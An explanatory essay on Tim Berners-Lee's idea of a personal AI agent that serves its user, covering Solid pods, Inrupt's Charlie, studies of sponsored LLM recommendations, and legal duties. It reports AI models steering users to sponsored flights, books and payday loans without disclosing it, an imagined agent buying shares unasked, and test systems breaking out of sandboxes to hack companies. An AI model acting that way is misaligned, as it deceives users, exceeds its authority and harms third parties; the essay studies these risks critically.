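# Tim Berners-Lee's vision of AI agents that work for the user

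## The argument for an AI that works for its user

Tim Berners-Lee is the British computer scientist who invented the World Wide Web in 1989 while working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He wrote the first web client and server the following year, according to *Tim Berners-Lee*, his biography on the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) site. Since 2017 he has argued that a personal AI assistant should work for the person who uses it, not for the company that built it. He calls this assistant Charlie. It began as a thought experiment, and since 2026 Charlie has also been the name of a product that his company, Inrupt, is building.

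The product runs on Solid, an open web protocol Berners-Lee started at MIT. On most of today's web, each company stores the data its apps collect. Under Solid, people keep their data in a personal online data store, or pod, and apps request access to particular items. The owner can grant that access and later revoke it, according to Nextgov's *The man who built the web wants to fix it* (2026). In a 2022 message to a W3C mailing list, Berners-Lee listed what Solid adds to the web: a single sign-in that works everywhere, standard access control, and a common interface between apps and pods, so developers can write new apps without changing the store.

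Berners-Lee and John Bruce founded Inrupt to bring Solid into commercial use. Bruce is the chief executive and Berners-Lee is the chief technology officer. The company offers businesses a version of the pod that it calls a data wallet.

An AI agent runs on the same kind of large language model (LLM) as a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Genasci Smith, Wu and King write in a Stanford issue brief that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent carries out tasks of several steps using other software and databases. The user sets the goal and the agent picks the actions. A user can ignore slanted advice from a chatbot, but an agent with the same slant may already have made a purchase.

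### Charlie works for Bob

The argument goes back to a short note on the W3C site, *Charlie works for Bob* (Berners-Lee, 2017). Berners-Lee imagines Bob, who is fed up with Alexa, Siri and the other AIs around him, "who all seemed to work for other people", and so gets Charlie, an AI that works for him.

Most of the note is a conversation one morning while Bob is on his exercise bike. A meeting has moved, so Charlie suggests extending the workout to an hour. Charlie reports that several people made offers for Bob's art overnight, but none makes sense after fees. It has put a little money into a start-up, mainly to give Bob something in common with his mother-in-law. Vegan relatives are coming on Saturday, and Bob recently liked a dish at an Indian café whose cook has never published the recipe. Charlie has read the cook's dozen books, worked out how he would probably make the dish, and found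 a way to buy the ingredients for 12% less. It has also looked for family birthday presents, but is unsure of its choices and asks Bob to look at them.

Bob asks twice whom Charlie works for, and the second time Charlie answers, "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob." Berners-Lee does not define the three adverbs in the note. "Legally" fits the comparison with a doctor or lawyer that he has drawn since, and "algorithmically" presumably concerns the goals that developers build into the software. The scene also shows how much authority he has in mind for Charlie, since Bob hears about the start-up investment only after Charlie has made it.

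Berners-Lee then draws out the reasoning. Bob trusts Charlie because Charlie works for him. Because he trusts it, he opens up his financial, health and social data. With access "across the board" Charlie does a better job, and so Bob trusts it more. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. An assistant serves whoever builds it and pays for it.
2. People will share all their data only with an assistant that serves them.
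3. Data joined across health, money and social life gives better answers than the same data kept apart.

If all three hold, a loyal assistant becomes both more useful and more trusted than its rivals, and the advantage reinforces itself. The note leaves open how Bob would get his data. He might get angry and demand it, regulators might grant it to him, or a new architecture might have made it his from the start. Solid is Berners-Lee's attempt to build such an architecture.

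He has since tied the argument to a contrast between two kinds of business. In an "attention economy", companies capture people's attention and sell it to advertisers. In an "intention economy", which he describes in *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn’t be afraid of AI*, technology helps people achieve what they set out to do. ProjectVRM, which wants customers to deal with sellers on terms the customers help to set, uses the same phrase and argues that sellers stand to gain too, because what customers want goes far beyond what companies can guess by watching them. Berners-Lee places Bob's assistant in the intention economy and sees a risk that the AI platforms will repeat the history of social media.

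### Does an assistant serve whoever pays for it?

Google put advertisements into its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Researchers have since tested what LLMs do when the operator's interests differ from the user's.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 LLMs in the role of a travel company's booking assistant. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, told each model that the company had arrangements with certain airlines, and encouraged but did not require it to favour them. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had two to choose from. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

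Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models gave the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to poorer users. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a specific non-sponsoring airline, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when the models raised the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time.

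The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objected that this only shows LLMs following instructions and is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers real customers. It also complained that the researchers equate the best flight with the cheapest. The first objection seems right about deployed products, but it is less damaging to Berners-Lee's premise, which concerns what an assistant does when its owner has something to sell. And since the instruction was only a nudge, the large differences between models are some evidence of how their defaults differ.

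A follow-up by Wu and colleagues complicates the picture. They varied the commission (1, 10 or 20%) and the user's wealth ($400 to $200,000), then fitted a model in which the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight equal

α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γ·r·c₁

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The term α captures a model's baseline lean towards the sponsor, β its sensitivity to what the dearer ticket costs the user, and γ its sensitivity to what the company earns. Most models responded to the user's side of the ledger. Their response to the commission was less consistent; for Gemini 3 Pro the estimates of β and γ were 2.57 and 0.01. This is not how a salesperson on commission behaves. Many of the models leaned towards the sponsor because the prompt suggested it, and eased off when the ticket would hurt. (Wu and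 colleagues caution that a model with a very high baseline has little room left to respond to commission.)

When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models moved in that direction, though often not all the way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini moved the other way, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to make an assistant loyal "algorithmically" by writing loyalty into its prompt.

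None of these trials involved a human customer. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 regular readers of e-books and had each choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked those titles higher, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading LLMs.

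| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted titles |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored titles shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an accuracy score, in which people who noticed no bias count as zero. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The large increase came when the operator told the chatbot to persuade, and labels did little to undo it.

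It is harder to say whether the readers lost anything. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people whom the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) rightly notes that a model's choice of product in any of these experiments does not measure how much a person benefits. A randomly chosen novel is also unlikely to do much harm. A payday loan can do more, and when Maier and colleagues repeated the work of Wu and colleagues on twelve models, the two from OpenAI promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

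The same replication found a simple defence, which is for the user to first ask for a neutral comparison table, a request of about thirty tokens. Sponsored flight recommendations then fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53% to zero across the two OpenAI models. Software between a person and a chatbot could add this request every time. That is a decent practical argument for something like Inrupt's Charlie, but a partial one, because Maier and colleagues think only safety training by developers can deal with the loans.

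The evidence above concerns paying sponsors. There is less evidence that LLMs favour their own makers without being prompted to, and it is mixed. In the word-association tasks of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. An experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026) was closer to ordinary use. Models responded to a post that sometimes tagged an AI company by estimating the chance that LLMs would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change their estimates when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google.

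The experiments support a narrower version of the first premise, that an assistant tends to serve whoever writes its standing instructions, to a degree that varies a great deal by model. The models in the two main studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates can change over time. Maier and colleagues measured 45% for GPT-4o where the original figures implied about 71%, and they suspect that OpenAI had retrained it in between. But the operator still writes the instructions, and advertising gives it a reason to write them against the user's interests.

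Users would not necessarily be better off without advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of LLM platforms that sell both subscriptions and advertising. In the model, sponsored answers may fit the user's needs less well, but advertising revenue can make it profitable to give good service to people who would get nothing useful under subscriptions alone. Somebody has to pay for a loyal assistant too. The first premise also applies to Inrupt's Charlie, and in *Charlie*, Bruce (2026) pitches it to banks.

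### Do people withhold data from assistants they distrust?

Fortune (2023) quotes Berners-Lee on the second premise: "if [Charlie] really works for me, I will trust [it] with all my data". On this view, loyalty is enough to get users to share their data. The argument also requires that users withhold that data from assistants that aren't loyal, because otherwise the platforms would get it anyway and the loyal assistant would have no head start.

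Inrupt offers evidence that people distrust AI. When it presented Charlie at the SXSW festival in London in June 2026, the moderator asked who "doesn't quite trust AI completely", and nearly every hand went up, according to Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026). The company also cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life rose from 37% in 2021 to half. But even slight doubt was enough to raise a hand at the festival, and the Pew figure measures concern. Neither result shows what people do with private data such as their bank statements.

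Inrupt's own chief executive, Bruce, gave evidence against that point the same month, telling CNET that people already upload financial information to LLMs. The writer John Battelle did so even though he shares much of Berners-Lee's outlook. In *Baring It All To Claude*, Battelle (2026) says that as a rule he does not trust centralized platforms, and calls Google and Anthropic the lesser of two evils. Despite deep reservations, he says he gave Claude a year of his financial transactions and an 89-page overview of his entire financial life, because he and his wife were auditing nearly thirty years of investments and he wanted help with a job he loathed.

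One man's finances are not "all the data in his life", but people can give a platform the rest one upload at a time. That could happen even if, as Berners-Lee could reply, few people would hand over their medical records, messages and bank accounts together. According to the announcement for Inrupt's session at SXSW London, *Meet Charlie* (2026), every AI platform is "quietly building a file on you" and calling it memory. If that is true, the platforms are already accumulating joined-up personal data without having earned the trust that the 2017 note treats as a requirement.

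Another problem with the loop is that a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to whose side an assistant is on. Bob's trust grows because Charlie does a good job, but a disloyal assistant can also do a good job, or appear to. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who used the chatbots reported a better experience and more satisfaction than people who used the search page, including those the chatbot was steering towards sponsored books.

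The second premise works better as advice that people should keep their most revealing data for an assistant that serves them than as a prediction that they will. Berners-Lee's more recent wording leans this way. In his essay on the fear of AI, he writes that for a personal AI to be trustworthy, "we must have ultimate control" of the data. The note gives a somewhat different ground for trust. Solid can let Bob control who reads his pod, but it cannot ensure that those readers act in his interest.

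### The running shoes

The third premise is the most intuitive. A Boston magazine profile gives an early hypothetical example, a running app built on Solid that could look at the writer's blood chemistry, his diet, his past race times and the weather on those days, and his friends' race times. Berners-Lee adds that it might recommend a running partner. No single company holds all of that data. In a Financial Times article quoted in Inrupt's *The Web’s Inventor on Building AI That Benefits Everyone* (2025), he says that the "real magic" happens when people can link data that now sits in separate places.

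Inrupt tested a version of this in late 2024, again with a runner, and Berners-Lee described the demonstration in a W3C note called "Charlie Works". Inrupt asked two assistants which running shoes to buy. Charlie could read a simulated user's pod, while the other, a general-purpose AI, had no information about the user. Charlie could fit its suggestions to that runner, but the general AI had only its training on the open web, so it could only give advice for runners in general. Tech Times' *Charlie AI Assistant Puts Users First* (2026), which summarises the note, describes Charlie's suggestions as highly personalized and more useful than the general AI's. Berners-Lee retold the example in Barcelona in March 2026, telling the audience, "Claude doesn't understand anything about you, but Charlie does." In Nextgov's account of the talk, the useful facts were that the user was training for a half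 marathon, how many miles they ran each week, and whether they ran on roads or trails.

The result is believable and not very surprising, since a human shop assistant would also do better after asking how far the customer runs. But it has a gap as evidence for the wider argument, because the two assistants differed in what they knew, and nothing in the set-up made one loyal and the other disloyal. If the user had pasted the same training log into Claude, as Battelle did with his finances, Claude might well have given much the same answer. A test of loyalty would give two assistants the same pod, tell one that a shoe company pays commission, and compare what they recommend. Wu and colleagues did something close to this with flights.

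The demonstration also uses facts that bear directly on the question, and Berners-Lee himself has doubts about what happens with a large and messy archive. In another of his W3C notes, he recalls that Google let its chatbot Bard read users' Gmail in September 2023. When the journalist Kevin Roose tried it on his own mail, Berners-Lee suspects, Bard did not gain the insight that a person would have had. His tentative explanation is that Google had shown Bard the email but had not trained it on email, so it had not learned how things in one man's correspondence connect, as it had for public matters. LLMs have improved enormously since then, so the example is weak evidence about current systems. But it illustrates the difference between having access to joined data and being able to use it, and a pod supplies only the access. Berners-Lee also concludes from the episode that this kind of access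 is easiest when one company holds both the data and the AI, which favours the platforms he wants to displace.

More data also makes a disloyal assistant more dangerous. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was roughly 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters. The facts an assistant uses to find suitable shoes would also help it persuade the user to buy unsuitable ones. This danger seems a better argument for loyalty than the trust loop, because it holds even if people keep giving their data to companies they distrust.

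A loyal agent can also cost its user money by revealing information about them. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) examines LLM buyers that shop for wireless headphones in a conversation of up to four turns with a seller's agent. The seller most wants to know the highest price the customer would pay, because it could then charge that price. The buyer agent's messages depend on the description of the customer it was given, so they give the seller evidence of that price. An agent that has read its user's bank records could reveal far more than one that has been told only which headphones to look for.

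## The comparison with a doctor or lawyer

When Charlie tells Bob that it works for him "legally", the word implies a relationship that a court would recognise. Berners-Lee has since explained that relationship by comparing Charlie with various professionals. In February 2023 he told a CNBC podcast that Charlie would legally "work for" its user, just like an agent or a lawyer, as Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune. In March 2024 he predicted an assistant "which you can trust, and it works for you, like a doctor", and added that people might have to fight for it, according to Business Today's *Web inventor Berners-Lee says in 35 years people will trust AI* (2024). He gave the fullest version in his Guardian article of September 2025, where Charlie works for you like your doctor or lawyer, "bound by law, regulation and codes of conduct". He returned to a shorter version in January 2026, when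 he said he wanted an AI that works for him "the way my doctor works for me", according to a blogger's notes on a talk, *Mark Scott in Conversation with Sir Tim Berners-Lee* (2026).

Doctors and lawyers are rather different models for an assistant. A lawyer acts in the client's name, and the client is bound by what the lawyer signs, while a doctor mostly advises and treats, and asks for consent before doing anything serious. The Charlie of the 2017 note, which screens offers and spends money, behaves more like the lawyer. The Guardian wording is the most useful because it gives a reason for the trust. Patients can let a surgeon they met that morning operate on them because the rules hold whatever the surgeon is like.

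### What binds a human professional

Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe special legal duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen note in *Symposium*. Rules on conflicts of interest, licensing and liability enforce those duties. Some of these duties and rules are much easier to apply to software than others.

Loyalty means putting the client's interests ahead of one's own. An AI has no income to protect, but the company behind it does and may be tempted to put that first. The nearest equivalent to a loyal lawyer would be a model trained and instructed to favour the user, and a company that has promised to keep it that way. The promise matters because instructions alone can backfire, as they did with GPT-5.1 in the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues. A company that owed its users loyalty would have to look for such failures, and might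 have to pay for the ones it missed.

Care means doing the job as competently as a reasonable colleague would. Courts can apply that test to a doctor because other doctors can testify about normal practice. AI agents have no settled practice, so published tests and safety standards would have to take its place. Care is also separate from loyalty, since an entirely loyal Charlie could still misread a bank statement. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, compare AI agents with brokers and estate agents, who act for others on incomplete information and can make honest mistakes.

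Solid provides some of the confidentiality a client expects from a lawyer by letting Bob decide who reads his pod. Legal privilege also generally lets clients keep their conversations with a lawyer out of court, and access controls cannot create that privilege. If a court ordered the company that stores Bob's pod to hand over the contents, the company would need a legal ground for refusing.

Conflicts of interest may be harder to avoid for AI than for people. A law firm cannot ordinarily act for both sides of a sale, but a single model could run both Bob's agent and the shop's. That may be harmless if the two copies share no information and follow separate instructions, but Bob has no way to check. Professional rules often handle a conflict by having the lawyer disclose it and letting the client decide. Labels had only a weak effect in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which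 gives some reason to doubt that disclosure would work for chatbots. In *Write the next chapter of the World Wide Web with its inventor*, Inrupt advertises an AI with the best interests of "both organizations and their customers", which a lawyer would struggle to promise to two parties to the same deal.

Licensing bodies admit doctors one at a time, after years of training, and can strike them off. A licence for an AI would have to cover a particular version of a model together with its instructions, and the regulator would need to review the licence whenever the company changed either. The threat of losing a licence worries a doctor, who would lose a livelihood, but with an AI it could worry only the company behind the model.

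The comparison is weakest on liability. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, who usually carries insurance, but nobody can sue the AI agent Charlie, which owns nothing and is not a legal person. For Charlie to work "legally" for its user, Bob, some person or company has to owe Bob the duty that a doctor owes a patient.

### Who would owe the duty?

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has made American courts consider who is acting when an agent acts. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional Assistant, which a user can tell to buy something on Amazon, such as toilet paper. Amazon told Perplexity that the Assistant was not allowed on its site. According to *Ninth Circuit* (Masnick, 2026), an article on the technology blog Techdirt, Perplexity kept letting people use the Assistant there and got round Amazon's block by leaving out the line of text that would have identified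 the software.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation. On that view, a user can let an agent into their Amazon account, but Amazon can still bar the agent from its computers.

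The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the injunction in August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as meaning a person. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", however advanced it is. They also thought the user, rather than Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon, because the requests came from the user's browser and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this the right conclusion both legally and technically. In September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

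The ruling is good news for anyone building an agent for users because it weakens one of Amazon's legal means of keeping such agents out. Masnick points out that Amazon designs its shop to get people to buy more than they came for, and that this doesn't work on an agent that buys only what the user asked for. Amazon therefore has a motive to block these agents.

The ruling is narrow, though, because it concerns a preliminary injunction under one statute. The judges noted "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that they also wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for agentic AI. Since the ruling depended heavily on the user's browser, an agent that contacted shops from its supplier's own servers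 might be treated differently. And if the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks the law. The judges worried about this, and cited the risk of criminal liability for ordinary users as a further reason to reject Amazon's theory.

Companies can also make users responsible by contract. Grok Bot is an agent that phones businesses for paying subscribers and can wait on hold, negotiate a bill or book an appointment. Its terms make the subscriber legally responsible for the calls, including compliance with recording and robocall laws, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). A subscriber in a state that requires everyone's consent to a recording therefore carries a legal risk from a call they did not make and may not have heard.

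Such terms partly match the rules for human agents, so they are not simply unfair. If Bob hires a person to negotiate for him, he is usually bound by whatever that person agrees to within their authority. In return, the person answers to Bob, who can sue them for disloyalty or carelessness. If Bob uses software instead, he still answers to outsiders, but no one answers to him unless the law or a contract makes a company do so. American rules of professional conduct generally stop a lawyer from limiting malpractice claims in advance unless the client has separate legal advice. No comparable profession-wide rule governs the suppliers of AI agents.

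The firm that supplies the agent is probably the best candidate to owe the user a duty of loyalty. It writes the standing instructions, takes the money and decides whether to admit sponsors, so it has the most control over whose interests the agent serves. It makes more sense to sue the maker of the underlying model when the model is defective, but that maker may serve thousands of suppliers and know nothing about Bob, the user. Bob sets the goals and grants the permissions, so it seems reasonable for him to answer to outsiders for what he asked for, but he cannot usefully owe a duty of loyalty to himself.

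When several firms are involved, each could blame another. Komaitis and Chowdhury warn that as actions pass through chains of agents, platforms and tools, records may still show who did what even though "accountability disappears in practice". They describe proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, to tie an agent's identity to whoever authorised it. These proposals could settle the facts of a dispute, but courts would still need a rule about who pays.

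### Information fiduciaries

The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed one such rule for companies that hold personal data. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) presents it as a way to protect digital privacy without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A law that restricts what a company does with information can look like a restriction on speech. Yet few people think free speech entitles a doctor to publish a patient's secrets, and Balkin wants to extend that reasoning to data companies. An information fiduciary, under the definition discussed in Haupt's *Platforms as Trustees* (2020), is a person or business with "special duties with respect to the information they obtain" through its relationship with someone else.

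In the abstract of his restatement in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020), Balkin argues that the law should treat digital companies as fiduciaries because people depend on them. He says these companies use people's data to predict and control what they do, and sell others access to those people.

Khan and Pozen object that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders. Facebook's shareholders profit when it gathers more data and holds people's attention for longer, so directors who put users first would often have to act against the business they run. In a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they write that the proposal could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and that even this would undercut directors' duties, weaken the principles of fiduciary law, or both. In *A Skeptical View of Information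 Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019), they also worry that the idea will make people complacent about the platforms' structural power and lead them to give up too early on stronger regulation.

Balkin replies that directors' duties to shareholders apply only within the law. Directors may not poison a river to raise profits, and if a statute required loyalty to users, obeying it would be part of running the company properly. This seems legally right, since asset managers have shareholders of their own and still owe fiduciary duties to their clients. But his reply answers the practical objection less well, because a company that depends on advertising will press for the narrowest possible reading of any duty that threatens its income.

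The objection is weaker against a company whose users pay it directly, because loyalty would cost it much less. On structural power, Berners-Lee seems closer to the critics than to Balkin. The notes on his January 2026 talk summarise him as calling regulation necessary but insufficient, because laws can constrain behaviour while architecture shapes it by default. Balkin's duty is also too narrow for Charlie, because it covers only what a company does with information, and Charlie also spends money. An agent's supplier would need to take on something closer to the full duties of a human agent.

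The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who joined Inrupt in 2019 and so has an interest in its success, puts more weight on how the system is built. In *Privacy for Agentic AI*, he writes that a useful assistant will need as much access as an email provider or a smartphone has today, and that making it work will take "an extraordinary amount of trust". He says this requires integrity, which in computer security means assurance that data and software are correct and that nobody has tampered with them. He also worries about lock-in and favors standards that let people switch easily between AI models.

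A client can dismiss a lawyer and take the file to another. If Bob's data stays in his pod, he can do much the same with Charlie. The freedom to leave puts pressure on a supplier without a lawsuit, but only over failings that users notice, and hidden sponsorship is easy to miss.

### The start-up and the recipe

Two incidents from Bob's morning show that loyalty is not always enough. In the first, Charlie has "invested a little" in a start-up and tells Bob afterwards. Nothing suggests disloyalty, since Charlie gains nothing and has even considered Bob's relationship with his mother-in-law, but there is no sign that Bob authorised the purchase. A human agent's authority comes from what the principal has said or clearly implied, and an agent who exceeds it may have to compensate the principal for any loss. American stockbrokers, for instance, generally need a customer's written permission before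 they trade at their own discretion.

Bob may have given Charlie a budget for such purchases, in which case this one is unremarkable. But in the note, Charlie asks before buying groceries and asks Bob to look over the birthday presents, yet doesn't ask before buying the shares, the one purchase that could be hard to reverse. A sensible rule would require more confirmation for larger and less reversible acts. Komaitis and Chowdhury say anyone dealing with an agent should be able to establish, among other things, exactly what the person authorised, for how long, and whether they can revoke it. Without clear answers, Bob could be stuck with the shares. The start-up would have received a valid order from his account, and if Charlie is legally a tool, Bob would find it hard to argue that somebody else had placed it.

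The recipe raises a different problem, because Bob is delighted and any harm falls on someone else. The cook had kept this dish out of his books, and Charlie used those books as a "training set" to work it out. A keen amateur with cookbooks and a good palate could do the same, and the law mostly allows it. American copyright does not generally protect a bare list of ingredients, and trade secret law usually permits people to work out a secret from a product they obtained honestly. Doing this for one dinner party seems unlikely to cause much harm.

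The cook may have kept the recipe unpublished so that people would come to the café for the dish. If every customer has an assistant like Charlie, the assistants could together remove people's reason to come without any of them wronging its own user. Charlie has no reason to weigh the cook's interests if its whole duty is to Bob.

Doctors and lawyers also have duties to people other than their patients and clients. A lawyer may not lie to a court or help a client commit fraud, even if the client would benefit, and doctors in many places must report certain infectious diseases. The Guardian wording includes "codes of conduct", which leaves room for such limits. "Charlie works for Bob" does not mention them, and anyone who takes the comparison with a doctor or lawyer seriously has to add them.

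### Loyalty and the safety of others

Berners-Lee does not think that loyal assistants make AI safe in general. In his essay on the fear of AI, he says people should listen to the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, though he sets aside the science-fiction picture of robots turning on their creators. He imagines an AI that runs a company's public relations and becomes persuasive enough to manipulate the public. He also imagines one that runs the company itself, chooses goals against humanity's interests, and argues for upgrades to its own system until it is out of control. To reduce such risks, he writes, "the AI must be contained".

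The public relations example is a bigger problem for his own proposal. That AI does what its company wants, and the people it manipulates are not its clients, so it might be perfectly loyal. An agent that works for Bob could do similar harm on a smaller scale if Bob wanted to harass a neighbour, or if it chose a harmful way to reach an innocent goal he gave it.

Something like the second case happened in the summer of 2026. During testing, an OpenAI system found an unknown software flaw, used it to break out of its closed test environment, and then hacked into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had breached three companies during security tests. Some of the test prompts had told the models that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had made this untrue. Masnick thinks these systems were not going rogue but doing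 "literally what they were asked to do", by any means available. He reports a general consensus that prosecutors would be unlikely to prove that anyone broke the hacking law, partly because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. An agent can evidently harm a third party while pursuing its assigned goal, without anyone clearly having broken that law. Victims might still have other claims, such as negligence.

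To address dangers on this scale, Berners-Lee wants global collaboration instead of an arms race between companies or nations. He proposes a "CERN-like institution for AI safety", a neutral place where leading researchers would build guardrails and work to keep the goals of increasingly powerful systems aligned with humanity's. CERN has no power over what others build, so a similar body for AI could develop tests of whether an agent will break into other people's computers to finish an errand, but governments would have to require companies to pass them.

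## How Charlie is meant to use and protect personal data

Professional duties and safety tests work only if somebody enforces them. Berners-Lee also wants technical limits on what an AI company can learn about a person. In Inrupt's design, Solid controls who can read the data, and Charlie alters whatever goes to an outside LLM. Solid's access control is well documented, but Inrupt has published little about how well the alterations work.

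### How a pod answers a request

Everyone who uses Solid has a WebID, a web address that identifies them and leads to a short profile. In an example from *Solid-OIDC Primer* (Morgan, Coburn and Bosquet, 2022), Alice wants a photo website to show her an album from a friend's pod. She gives the site her WebID. The site finds her identity provider in her profile and sends her there to log in, so it never handles her password. The provider then gives the site a signed token that confirms who she is. The token works only with a cryptographic key that the site holds, so a thief who copies the token alone cannot use it.

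When the site asks for the album, the friend's server checks the token and then the album's access rule. The draft specification *Solid Protocol* (Capadisli, Berners-Lee and Kjernsmo) lets owners set such rules for individual files or folders, and distinguishes permission to read from permission to add or delete. The friend has given access only to Alice, so the server refuses anyone else who asks for the album.

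Inrupt's own server uses a more formal procedure, described in Inrupt's *Access Requests and Grants*. An app's request specifies which items it would access, whether it would read or change them, and for what purpose. If the owner approves, the grant has an expiry date, but the owner can revoke it sooner. The server checks the grant each time the app makes a request, so revocation takes effect at the app's next request. By default, a grant for a folder also covers everything inside it, so owners can easily share more than they intended.

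The server can enforce the expiry date but not the purpose, because an app can keep a copy of anything it has read. In the Solid forum thread *Preventing POD data from being copied*, a newcomer named Frito asked what would stop Facebook from copying data during a 24-hour grant and making money from it afterwards. Other members replied that nothing technical would, though a contract might. The Solid Project's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same answer and points Europeans to their legal right to have data deleted. *A Blockchain-driven Architecture for Usage Control in Solid* (2023) proposes an extra system to monitor what recipients do with data, because Solid cannot control data after it leaves the pod.

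This limit matters for Charlie because every question it sends to ChatGPT or Claude creates a copy outside the pod. Bob can revoke Charlie's access to his salary, but he cannot take back a figure that Charlie has already sent. An agent with access to everything is also an obvious target for attackers, who would gain the same access if they took control of it.

### What Charlie sends to an outside LLM

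In June 2026, Inrupt described how Charlie handles a user's question. Charlie selects relevant data from the user's vault as context for the LLM and removes information that identifies the user directly. It then obfuscates the rest, so that the details remain accurate enough for a useful answer but too imprecise to single out one person. The result goes to an outside LLM. According to Inrupt's product page, Charlie also recommends which LLM to use. In AFP's *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026), Berners-Lee says that Charlie will "tweak" personal information so that the AI tool "gets a picture" but cannot use it to identify anyone.

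According to the SXSW London announcement, Charlie also shows the user exactly what it is about to send. That could be a useful check, although someone who asks ten questions a day will probably stop reading what Charlie shows them.

The sources are less clear about where Charlie chooses and alters the data. The announcement describes data leaving "your device", whereas Inrupt's June account describes it leaving the vault, which a bank or telecoms company may hold. Charlie needs the unaltered data to do this work, so whoever runs the computer it uses may be able to read that data too.

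Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed Berners-Lee and Bruce at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He said he had heard plenty of pitches for data vaults, but never "feed false data to an LLM to protect yourself", according to Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie “the most interesting thing in tech”* (2026). He also said the drawback is that a less accurate picture of the user may produce a less accurate answer.

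### Saving for a house

In the following example of this trade-off, the figures, the lending rule and the savings scheme are all invented. Nadia is 38, earns £40,000 and lives in Ludlow, a small English town. She asks how long she needs to save for a house and where to keep the money. The house costs £200,000 and a bank will lend her 4.5 times her salary, or £180,000, so she needs a deposit of £20,000. She has £8,000 and saves £500 a month, so she will have the deposit in 24 months. She also qualifies for a savings scheme that pays a bonus to people who join before they turn 40.

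| Detail | True value | Change that leaves the advice intact | Change that spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 38 | 36: she can still join the scheme | 41: the LLM leaves the scheme out |
| Town | Ludlow | A town with similar house prices | A city where the house costs £260,000: the wait becomes 12 years |
| Salary | £40,000 | £41,000, if she asks only where to keep her savings | £41,000, if she asks how long to save: the wait becomes 15 months |

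Overstating her salary by 2.5% cuts the estimated time to save the deposit from 24 months to 15, because she saves the small difference between her income and her spending. The error doesn't change the advice about where to keep the money, since a savings account suits her better than shares over either period.

So a change that is safe for one question may make the answer to another wrong. Before Charlie can pick a harmless false age, it also has to know that the scheme has an age limit, which is already part of the answer.

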